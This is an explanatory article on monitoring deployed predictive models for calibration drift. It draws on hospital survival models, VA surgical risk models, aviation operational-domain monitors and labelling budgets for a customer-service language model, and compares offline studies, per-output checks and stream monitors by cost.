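The COVID-19 pandemic changed hospital care unusually fast. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) used records from 12 New York hospitals to study models that predict whether a patient will survive 28 days. They developed the models on 7,346 patients admitted to 11 of the hospitals in March and April 2020, and tested them offline on 1,889 patients from the twelfth. They then applied the models to 25,677 patients admitted to all 12 hospitals over the next two years.

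Their measure, the integrated calibration index, resembles ECE but compares predictions with a smooth curve instead of bins. For the main model, the average gap was 4.7 percentage points in the offline test and 11.9 points among the later patients. Ranking performance fell only slightly, from 77.2% to 75.8%. Survival rose from 77% among the early patients to 89% among the later ones, which is about as large as the 11.9-point gap, so most of the error was probably in the overall level of the predictions.

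The researchers replayed the records in order to test a monitor that corrects the model:

1. Wait 28 days after admission, so that every patient's outcome is available.
2. Take the latest 2,000 patients and calculate the average gap.
3. If it exceeds three percentage points, update the model using those patients.
4. Move the window forward by 500 patients and repeat.

With these updates, the average gap over the two years fell from 11.9 points to between 1.4 and 2.1, depending on the type of update. Over a wide range of decision thresholds, following the original model would have been worse than the best policy of treating all patients alike, while the updated models were generally useful.

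The window makes the monitor slow to respond to a sudden change. Suppose the model is calibrated until Monday, when a new treatment raises every patient's chance of survival by eight points. After 500 more admissions, a quarter of the patients in the window have come since the change, and the average gap is two points. After 1,000 it is four points, which triggers an update. The hospitals admitted about 36 patients a day, so this takes four weeks, and the outcomes take another four to come in. The update then removes only about half the error, because half the patients in the window came before the change.

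A smaller window would react faster but give more false alarms. If 11% of patients die, a 95% interval for the death rate extends about 1.4 points either way with 2,000 patients and 2.7 points with 500, which is nearly as large as the three-point trigger. Levy and colleagues chose their settings by comparing alternatives, and a hospital that has fewer patients or treats a slower-moving disease would need different ones.

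### Intercept, slope or retraining?

After an alarm, the smallest correction adjusts only the intercept, which multiplies all the odds by the same number. A larger correction also adjusts the slope, as Platt scaling does. If an intercept adjustment halves the odds, a probability of 80% becomes 67% and one of 20% becomes 11%. A slope of 0.5 with no change to the intercept also turns 80% into 67%, but it raises 20% to 33%. A hospital that checked only patients given a probability of 80% could not tell which correction it needed.

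*Retraining* fits new weights for the individual inputs, so it can fix errors that adjusting the intercept and slope can't. If a new treatment helps only younger patients, a younger and an older patient who previously had the same prediction now have different risks, but adjusting the intercept and slope would still give them the same prediction. However, retraining estimates many more numbers from the same recent patients, and a window of 2,000 patients with 11% mortality contains only about 220 deaths.

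Levy and colleagues compared these options on three kinds of model. The figures are average gaps in percentage points.

| Update | Survival calculator | Logistic regression | Decision trees (XGBoost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 11.6 | 10.9 |
| Intercept only | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Intercept and slope | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Retraining with the same inputs | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Retraining with a new choice of inputs | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

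Adjusting one number removed most of the error in every model, and retraining added little. For the decision trees, retraining with a new choice of inputs also lowered ranking performance from 76.2% to 73.6%. These results favour small corrections, at least when the main change is in the overall death rate. In other settings, retraining may be worth the extra data. Jenkins and colleagues describe a statistical procedure for choosing between updates that sometimes selected a full revision over an intercept adjustment, even in small samples.

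Frequent updates also change what a hospital has to validate. Jenkins and colleagues note that if a model changes after every patient, each version can be tested only on the next patient. They propose validating the updating system as a whole, by recording how well each prediction matches the outcome. They also point out that a patient whose condition hasn't changed may get a different risk estimate next month because the model has changed, and a doctor would have to explain the difference.

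### One correction for different groups

A correction based on all patients may not suit every group. In *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), Davis, Dorn and colleagues examined 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained models on cases from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then measured the models' performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

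They compared the original models with versions that a monitor updated. The monitor tracked a calibration curve that adapted to recent patients, and the drift detector ADWIN raised an alarm when the gaps grew. A statistical test then determined whether to leave the model alone, adjust the intercept, adjust both intercept and slope, or fit a more flexible curve, favoring small changes. Over ten years, the monitor updated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Four of the twelve updates came in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted surgery.

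The updates kept overall calibration stable, but their effects on differences between groups varied. Calibration gaps between Black and White patients mostly stayed stable with or without updates, but they widened in 2023 in the pneumonia and readmission models. The original pneumonia model's accuracy fell more for Black patients than for White patients. Updating the model improved accuracy for both groups but didn't close the gap.

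A smaller calibration gap between men and women isn't always an improvement. The original pneumonia model's gap narrowed because its calibration got worse for men and stayed about the same for women. Updating helped men more than women, so the updated model had a larger gap in the later years than the original did. Over the same period, the accuracy gap between the sexes grew in all three original models.

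Men made up 91% of the cases, so they largely determined each correction. Suppose a model's predictions are two points too high for men and correct for women. A single correction that fixes the average lowers everyone's predicted risk by about 1.8 points, which almost removes the error for men but makes the predictions for women about 1.8 points too low. A monitor that tracks only the overall average would show no remaining error.

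Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They tested many trends at a stricter significance level of 1% but did not adjust for the number of tests. Their estimates for women were often imprecise. The results are good evidence that group differences can change after deployment, but weaker evidence about any particular trend.

### Why look for the cause first?

A hospital can recalibrate a model without knowing why it drifted, but doing so may hide a repairable fault. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of illness for each of 200 patients, partly from a blood test. For 100 of them the test result is available, and 30 fall ill, as predicted. For the other 100 the result is late, so the software fills in a typical value, and 50 fall ill. Recalibrating the model to the overall rate of 40% could hide the problem with the late results.

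Raising the prediction from 30% to 40% makes the model look calibrated, but the prediction is now ten points too high for patients with a test result and ten points too low for those without one. When the laboratory catches up, it will be too high for everyone. Repairing the data feed would have corrected the predictions for both groups without changing the model.

Kopanitsa found signs of this kind of problem. In the intensive-care and sepsis models, missing inputs increased most among recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished clinical notes. Months with more missing inputs tended to have lower calibration slopes, with standardised coefficients from −0.21 to −0.42 across the four systems. The coefficients for patient demographics were only −0.03 to −0.06. Kopanitsa doesn't treat these associations as proof of cause, since some other change in the hospital could have led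 to both the missing data and the poor calibration.

A model can also become miscalibrated when hospitals change how they measure its inputs. Jenkins and colleagues cite research that found this in nine real examples. Checking a log of missing values, delays and equipment changes takes little time because the log can show problems with the inputs before any outcome is known.

Waiting for a full explanation can harm patients too. In spring 2020, doctors could see that survival was improving, and leaving predictions 12 points too low would not have helped patients. A temporary correction makes sense when the inputs look sound and the cause is plausible, as long as someone reviews it when conditions change again. If the inputs are unreliable, switching the model off may be safer. Davis and colleagues mention a hospital that temporarily disabled its sepsis model after alerts rose by 43% early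 in the pandemic.

### The US regulator's request for comment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addressed monitoring in its September 2025 *Request For Public Comment*. It observed that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks. The agency accepted that these tests can establish a baseline, but said they are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

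In a request for public comment on AI-enabled medical devices, the FDA asked which measures hospitals and manufacturers use, what triggers a closer evaluation, and how they respond when performance declines. It said the request was not draft or final guidance and did not propose a policy change. Most of the agency's earlier guidance on real-world evidence concerned one-time studies, according to *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Covington.

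The comment period closed on December 1, 2025, and it is unclear whether the responses have led to new guidance. *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes the agency's research programme on detecting changes in a device's inputs, monitoring its outputs and finding the causes of changes in performance. The programme develops methods but doesn't set requirements.

### Declaring where a model works

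In aviation, the *operational design domain* (ODD) is the declared set of conditions within which a component should work. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) quotes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) definition, which covers the range of each condition and the distribution of values within that range. The definition also allows the limit on one condition to depend on another condition. For example, a camera system might work up to a height of 50 metres at noon but only up to 30 metres at dusk.

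The definition includes the distribution because checking the range alone can miss a shift. Suppose developers test a detector on flights spread evenly between 20 and 50 metres, and an operator then always flies at 48. Every image would pass a range check, but people would look smaller than in the average test image, so the offline result may be too optimistic. Only a monitor that tracks heights over many flights would detect the shift.

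Combinations of conditions can also go untested. Dividing four conditions into five bands each gives 625 combinations, and adding four image properties divided the same way gives 390,625. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines the domain through data, whereas developers of self-driving cars usually start from driving scenarios. Its categories, which include ordinary data, outliers, edge cases and novel data, help developers decide what to collect for testing.

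### A flight test with mannequins

Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built a monitor for a future air taxi. Before the taxi lands, a neural network searches images from a downward-facing camera for people on the ground. They tested it with a six-rotor drone at an airfield in October 2022, using mannequins in place of people. The researchers set the limits of the domain using the available training data and engineering judgement.

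| Condition | Declared limits | Test flights outside the limits | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 20–50 m | 10, 15 and 80 m | Changes how large people appear |
| Speed | 0–10 m/s | 15 m/s | Can blur the image |
| Camera angle | Within 10° of vertical | 45° forwards and backwards | Changes a person's outline |

The monitor also checked the drone's position, because the network relied on the plain background of the airfield. A separate monitor compared each image's brightness, saturation, contrast and number of edges with those of the training images. The software treated the network's output as trustworthy only if neither monitor found a problem.

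The researchers deliberately broke at least one limit on six of the twelve flights. They labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand and compared the network's detections with the labels. Across all flights, 74% of the detections were correct and the network found 51% of the mannequins. For images within the declared limits, the figures rose to 96% and 87%.

The declared limits therefore separated good conditions from bad ones, but the test measured detection, not calibration. The improvement also depends on how far outside the limits the researchers chose to fly, so it doesn't predict how much a monitor would help in ordinary service.

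Even within the limits, the network missed 13% of the mannequins. Torens and colleagues suggest that a hovering aircraft could examine the scene several times. If misses were independent, the network would miss the same person in three images only about 0.2% of the time. But successive images from a hovering aircraft look nearly alike, so whatever hides a person in one will probably hide them in the next.

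On the last flight, transparent tape over the lens simulated a damaged camera. Height, speed and angle were within their limits. Brightness, saturation and contrast were much the same as on the other flights, but the number of edges fell sharply. The highest score on the blurred images was 0.01, and the lowest on the others was 0.1. A monitor could detect this fault because the designers had included the number of edges, but another fault might leave all four image properties unchanged. All scores for unusual inputs share this weakness, since they can miss faults that don't affect the properties they measure.

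Detecting a problem is useful only if the aircraft can then do something safe, such as hover, fly to another landing site or hand control to a pilot. The proposed design also warns the pilot with a light and a count of images rejected in the last 30 seconds. Stricter limits reject more images, so the system is available less often. In the flight test, the monitor wasn't connected to the autopilot, so the test didn't show whether an aircraft would respond safely and in time.

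### European guidance and a late standard

EASA's 2024 guidance makes such monitors part of the safety case. The objectives that Torens and colleagues discuss include being able to monitor whether a system's inputs stay within the declared ranges and distribution, and whether its outputs meet a specified level of confidence. A confidence limit works as intended only if the model is well calibrated. If detections with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, a 95% limit lets through four times as many errors as its designers intended.

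*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report for EASA and the company Daedalean, explains how the monitor supports offline testing. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues write that guaranteeing performance on unseen data requires inputs from the right distribution. The report is for information only and isn't binding.

EASA is still developing the rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to the regulations for each part of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its guidance, which adds systems that can operate with little or no human supervision. Consultation on it closed on August 12.

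In a September overview for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) advised regulators to ask applicants how they detect and manage declining performance and data drift after deployment. In the same overview, EASA also asks for evidence before approval that the system works within its declared domain.

The technical standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983, is also unfinished. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the standards bodies responsible for it, aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026. Supporting documents are due in mid-2027.

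### When do the outcomes arrive?

A hospital can correct a survival model because it eventually finds out whether each patient survived in most cases, though treatment may have changed some of the outcomes. The landing system gets no such feedback before it must act. At 15 images a second, it can process 150 images during a ten-second hover without any confirmation that its outputs were correct. Its monitor can only check whether conditions resemble those in which the system performed well in offline tests.

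The scan model could use a declared domain as well. The hospital might accept only scans of adults, taken on two types of scanner and with enough contrast, and refer all other cases to a doctor. This would catch the child's scan and, with a suitable contrast limit, the scanner that gradually loses contrast, but not the pathologists' new definition of the disease.

Aviation can also collect outcomes after the fact. EASA's guidance calls for recording operational data, and people can label the images later, as the researchers did after the flight test. But ordinary flights provide few of the most important cases, such as those with a person on the landing site. Measuring a detection rate near 87% to within five points takes about 174 such cases, by the formula for a single band. If someone is there on one landing in 1,000, that means about 174,000 landings. Staged flights with mannequins produce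 these cases much faster, but only under the conditions the testers choose.

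## What does each approach cost, and which cases does it miss?

An offline study mainly requires developers to collect outcomes before launch. A per-output check takes computing and attention every time the model runs. Stream monitors use fewer resources per output, but they run for as long as the model does.

| | Offline characterisation | Per-output check | Stream monitor without outcomes | Stream monitor with outcomes |
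|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Hundreds or thousands per band and group | None in use, but often some to build it | None, until an alarm needs investigating | A steady supply |
| Computing | One run over the sample | Extra work on every output | Usually little | Very little |
| Added waiting | Launch waits for the outcomes | Users wait for the check | None for users | None for users, but alarms wait for outcomes |
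| Staff attention | One study per model version | Every flagged output | Every alarm | Labelling and every alarm |
| When the cost falls | Before use | With each output | Throughout use | Throughout use |
| Scope | The reference distribution | One output, but not its calibration | Changes in inputs and probabilities | Calibration of the labelled outputs |
| Typical miss | A later shift | A familiar input with a wrong probability | A new definition of the disease | A brief fault, or one in a small group |

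### One budget

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer 10,000 customer questions a day, and the model gives a confidence score with each answer. An expert can check an answer for $5. This price and the others below are assumptions, and a hospital that needs biopsies to check its model's answers would pay far more.

Before launch, the company wants to know the true frequency to within two percentage points in five confidence bands, separately for four groups of customers. By the earlier formula, each of the 20 combinations of band and group needs up to 2,401 outcomes, for a total of up to 48,020 outcomes costing $240,100. If the bands are centred on 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, about 32,650 outcomes are enough, and the cost falls to about $163,000.

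Each of the 20 intervals has a 5% chance of being wrong, so at least one is wrong about 64% of the time. Limiting the chance of any error to 5% across all 20 raises the maximum number of outcomes needed to about 114,000, or $571,000. Spending more also doesn't make rare cases arrive faster. If one group sends 2% of the questions and a fifth of its answers fall in a given band, a trial run yields only 40 suitable answers a day, so collecting 2,401 takes two months.

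During use, experts check a random 1% of the answers, which costs $500 a day. The $240,100 for the offline study would pay for 480 days of these checks. Half of all answers have 90% confidence, so the monitor gets 50 outcomes a day at that confidence level. The table uses the betting scores described earlier and excludes the delay before outcomes are known.

| Change among answers with 90% confidence | Time to alarm | Affected answers before the alarm |
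|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls to 80% for everyone | 1.4 days | 6,750 |
| Accuracy falls to 88% for everyone | 29 days | 142,500 |
| Accuracy falls to 80% in a group with 2% of the traffic | 67 days | 6,750 |
| Accuracy falls to 88% in that group | almost 4 years | 142,500 |

The last two rows assume a separate score for the small group. A single score for all customers would be nearly useless in those cases, because a fall to 80% in the group lowers the band's overall accuracy only from 90% to 89.8%. If the company runs one score for each of the four groups and splits the 5% false-alarm limit equally among them, the threshold rises from 20 to 80, and the 67 days become 99.

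If experts take a week to return their verdicts, the model gives another 35,000 answers with 90% confidence before the alarm for the larger fall. Checking more answers would not shorten that week. The monitor can also miss a short fault, because experts check only about four of the roughly 417 answers the model gives in an hour. Farran notes that PITMonitor, too, may never react to a brief deviation, because it needs evidence to accumulate.

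### How much labelling is worth paying for?

A higher labelling rate costs more each day but shortens the delay. Let b be the share of answers that experts check, L the average extra loss from each affected answer, and T the number of days between shifts. For the fall from 90% to 80%, the average daily cost is

50,000 b + 67.5 L / (bT).

The first term is the cost of labels and the second is the loss from answers affected before the alarm. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

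b = √( 67.5 L / (50,000 T) ).

If such a fall happens once a year and a wrong answer costs $270, then L is $27, because the shift makes one in ten affected answers wrong. The best rate is then 1%. If a wrong answer costs four times as much, the best rate doubles to 2%. The formula leaves out the loss during the wait for outcomes because that loss doesn't depend on b.

### Which outputs should experts label?

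The company can detect the larger fall sooner by labelling a higher share of the small group than of the other groups. Labelling 10% of the small group instead of 1% takes 18 more outcomes a day, which costs $90, and cuts the delay from 67 days to about a week.

The sample then contains too many answers from that group, which would distort an estimate of the overall error rate. To correct this, the company divides each outcome by the chance it had of being in the sample. Suppose experts find 10 errors among 98 answers from the other groups and 8 errors among 20 from the small group. The raw error rate is 18 in 118, or 15%. But each error in the other groups represents 100 errors and each one in the small group represents 10, so the estimate is 1,080 errors among 10,000 answers, or 10.8%.

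Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use the same correction when a model supplies a prediction for every case. Their estimate of the average outcome is

(1/n) Σ [ f(xᵢ) + (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) sᵢ/πᵢ ],

where πᵢ is the chance of labelling case i, and sᵢ is 1 if someone labels it and 0 otherwise. If f is the model's own confidence, the second part estimates the average gap between outcome and confidence. Computed within one band, it estimates that band's calibration gap.

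The estimate is most precise when πᵢ is proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error for that kind of case. Nobody knows this size in advance, so people usually label the cases the model seems most uncertain about. This can produce large errors in the estimate if the model is overconfident. If the company labels one in 1,000 of the answers given with 99% confidence, a single wrong answer among those labeled counts as 1,000 errors and raises the day's estimated error rate by ten percentage points.

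Li and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing targeted with uniform sampling, in proportions that depend on how good the uncertainty scores are. They tested the method by estimating a presidential candidate's approval rate from survey data, using a model they had deliberately trained on little data. Targeted sampling did worse than uniform sampling, and the mixture did better than both. The company could use a simple version of this by choosing half its checks uniformly at random. Every answer would then have at least a 0.5% chance of being checked, so no outcome would get a weight above 200.

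Targeted sampling can greatly reduce labelling costs when errors are rare. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, studied a production model at Amazon that was wrong 0.44% of the time. A random sample of 500 outputs would contain about two errors. They grouped the outputs by predicted class and model version, and within each group were more likely to sample outputs whose scores suggested an error. With 500 labels, their estimate of the error rate was about as precise as one from labelling 3,160 randomly chosen outputs. At $5 per label, that would save $13,300.

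For a credit model that was wrong 19% of the time, each label chosen with the same approach was worth only 1.4 random labels. On a small breast cancer dataset, choosing cases to label by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, though the difference was about the size of the margin of error. The published settings were selected from a larger set of trials, so a company that must choose its settings in advance may gain less.

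Two other methods try to make targeted labelling more dependable. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) learns the labelling rule from the data, because rules based directly on uncertainty scores work poorly when the scores are noisy. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines targeted labels with another model's predictions. The resulting estimate stays unbiased, and its confidence intervals reach the target coverage with substantially fewer labels.

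### Labelling more when something looks wrong

Labelling at a fixed rate of 1% yields as many outcomes on a quiet day as after a shift. The company could instead label few answers in quiet periods and many when it suspects trouble. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Yanze Cao (2026) proves that if a rule makes this decision from past outcomes alone, the worst-case delay in detecting a shift includes the time to gather evidence plus a wait of about 1/b outputs for the next label, where b is the labelling rate. At a rate of 0.2%, that wait is 500 outputs. A rule that also monitors the inputs can shorten the wait by labelling as soon as they change.

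Cao tested this on US census survey data, using models trained on Californians to predict income or travel time. When data from people in other states increased the error rate, the best of three methods based on past outcomes took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to raise an alarm as the method triggered by inputs. The input-triggered method's advantage was greatest when labels were scarcest.

The input trigger failed when errors became more common but the inputs stayed the same. At the lowest labelling rate for travel time, it missed the change in all 500 test streams, each 200,000 outputs long. A hybrid that could also react to past outcomes missed it in 49.

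The input trigger was also expensive when a shift did no harm. People in Washington, DC, differed from Californians, but the income model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9%. The trigger still requested about 99.8% of the labels. At that rate, the company would spend nearly $50,000 a day instead of $500, so any such system needs a daily spending limit.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a total labelling budget. The system labels a random sample of recent outputs, or a larger one when it detects signs of drift, and uses the sample to calculate an upper bound on the recent error rate. If the bound exceeds a limit, the system stops answering and hands cases to people. In tests with delayed outcomes, it almost never kept answering while the error rate was above the limit.

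This rule is cautious because it requires action unless the outcomes show that the model is safe. Ten errors among 100 labelled answers are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16%, so a company with a limit of 15% would hand over its cases even though the model was probably within the limit.

### What does it cost to check every output?

Repeated sampling is among the most expensive per-output checks for a language model. In the comparison by Zollo and colleagues, agreement across 100 answers was the best measure of confidence. If each extra answer costs one cent, 100 extra answers to every question cost the company $10,000 a day, 20 times its labelling budget. Five extra answers cost $500, as much as labelling 1% of the answers. If the model writes those five one after another, customers also wait about six times as long.

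A cheaper compromise is to generate extra answers only when a mistake would be serious.

*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for monitoring software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Five other models analyze each scan, and the radiologist sees how many of them agree with the main one. The method doesn't need access to the main model's internals, which most commercial products don't expose. But someone has to train the five models on labelled scans for each application.

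In a study of nearly 3,000 cases, warnings about uncertain positive results improved accuracy whether bleeding was common or rare. Warnings about negative results helped a little where bleeding was common, but where it was rare, the false alarms often outweighed the gains. Many of the system's own mistakes involved bleeds that radiologists also find hard to see, so the second opinion was weakest on the cases where doctors most needed it. The system's performance also differed by sex, age and race.

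### False alarms and tired staff

When serious errors are rare, even a good check raises mostly false alarms. Suppose ten of the company's 10,000 answers each day are seriously wrong, and a check flags eight of them along with 1% of the rest. Staff get about 108 flags a day, and only about 7% are real errors. Reviewing the flags at three minutes each takes more than five hours.

*From model failure to system harm* (2026) reports that people become less likely to accept alerts as they receive more of them. It also cites a model used throughout the US Veterans Health Administration whose false positives became more common over time. A check that was tolerable at launch can therefore become a burden, and staff may then ignore correct alerts too.

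Stream monitors raise fewer alarms, but the company has to investigate each one. It needs about 138 outcomes, which cost $690, to measure the accuracy of answers given with 90% confidence to within five percentage points. The company can easily afford two or three false alarms a year, but the four unreliable detectors in Farran's tests usually gave one within 2,500 cases, and the company would collect that many outcomes in 25 days.

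### What have hospitals measured?

There are few published figures for the actual cost of monitoring. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which only 28% reported implementation costs and 57% reported operating costs. They found no estimate of monitoring costs that other hospitals could use.

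The one figure for a one-time audit comes from Shah, of Stanford, who said in Scientific American that checking two models for fairness and reliability took eight to ten months and 115 hours of work. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $11,500, far less than the outcomes in the company's offline study. The delay may matter more, because the patients or the model can change in the meantime.

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe in *State of the AI* how a team at the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Software emails technical staff about failures daily, the team examines trends weekly, and users give feedback yearly. The weekly counts showed that two algorithms had stopped receiving scans. In one case, technologists had changed the description of a type of scan, so the software no longer recognised it. Counting runs takes little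 effort, and it revealed a fault that no calibration test would have found, because there were no outputs to test.

Software can detect when an algorithm crashes, but a person has to notice when it outlines the wrong part of an image. For three of the algorithms, specialists already correct the outlines as part of their normal work and the team keeps the corrected versions, so collecting these outcomes takes almost no extra work.

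Automation can remove the outcomes that routine work provides for checking calibration. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that if radiologists no longer read the X-rays that software calls normal, hospitals can't compare the software's readings with theirs. It suggests having radiologists read a random sample of these X-rays. This monitoring would use up part of the saving from automation.

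Someone also has to act on what a monitor finds. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's monitoring plans, which name the person responsible for each measure and the action to take when it changes. Keyes and colleagues list effort and cost among the obstacles for health systems with few resources. But going without monitoring can be risky. Wang and Wang describe a US health system, UW Health, where the accuracy of diagnosis codes in AI-drafted notes fell from 79% to 35% after a template change. Staff found the decline through monitoring and redesigned the template.

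### Errors that nobody can undo

Suppose one answer in 100,000 leads a customer to do something irreversible, such as delete the only copy of important records. At about 10,000 answers a day, this happens about once every ten days. Experts who check a random 1% of answers would find one such case about every 1,000 days. Checking every answer afterwards would find them all, but only after the customers had lost their records.

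An offline study can't practically rule out such errors either. To show with 95% confidence that they occur less than once in 100,000 answers, the company needs about 300,000 outcomes without a single case, which would cost $1.5 million. The result would still apply only to the reference distribution.

The company has to prevent the harm. It could require a person to approve every deletion, or keep deleted records for 30 days. If one answer in 1,000 involves a deletion, a person has to approve ten a day, which is less work than checking 100 random answers. Keeping the records for 30 days also gives the other checks time to find a mistake while it can still be reversed.

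### Which conditions favour which approach?

When outcomes are cheap and arrive quickly, it makes sense to spend more on monitoring and less on the offline study. With a margin of five percentage points instead of two, the study needs at most 384 outcomes per combination, or about $38,400 for all 20. The savings would pay for labelling 1% of the answers for more than 400 days, which would also reveal later shifts. The company still needs the smaller study because a badly calibrated model could do damage from the first day.

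A large offline study is the better choice when outcomes take years and the population rarely changes. An insurer that learns a claim's outcome after three years can't use it to correct this month's predictions. The insurer can compare new claims with those in the study, but that won't reveal concept shift.

A stream monitor that doesn't use outcomes is most useful when problems usually change the inputs, such as when hospitals replace scanners. Staff can use its alarms to decide when to collect outcomes, so they don't have to collect many all the time. It needs a backup wherever outcomes can change while the inputs stay the same. The simplest backup is to collect outcomes for a small random sample of cases.

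Per-output checks are worth running when mistakes have serious consequences, staff can handle the flagged cases, and bad outputs tend to look unusual. Flagging an output has no effect if staff have no time to handle it or the model must answer anyway.

Every kind of stream monitor is slow to detect changes when volume is low. With ten answers a day, half of them at 90% confidence, checking every answer costs only $50 a day. But the monitor would need about two weeks to detect that accuracy on the 90%-confidence answers had fallen to 80%, and most of a year to detect a fall to 88%. With so few answers, an expert can check each one before the customer sees it.
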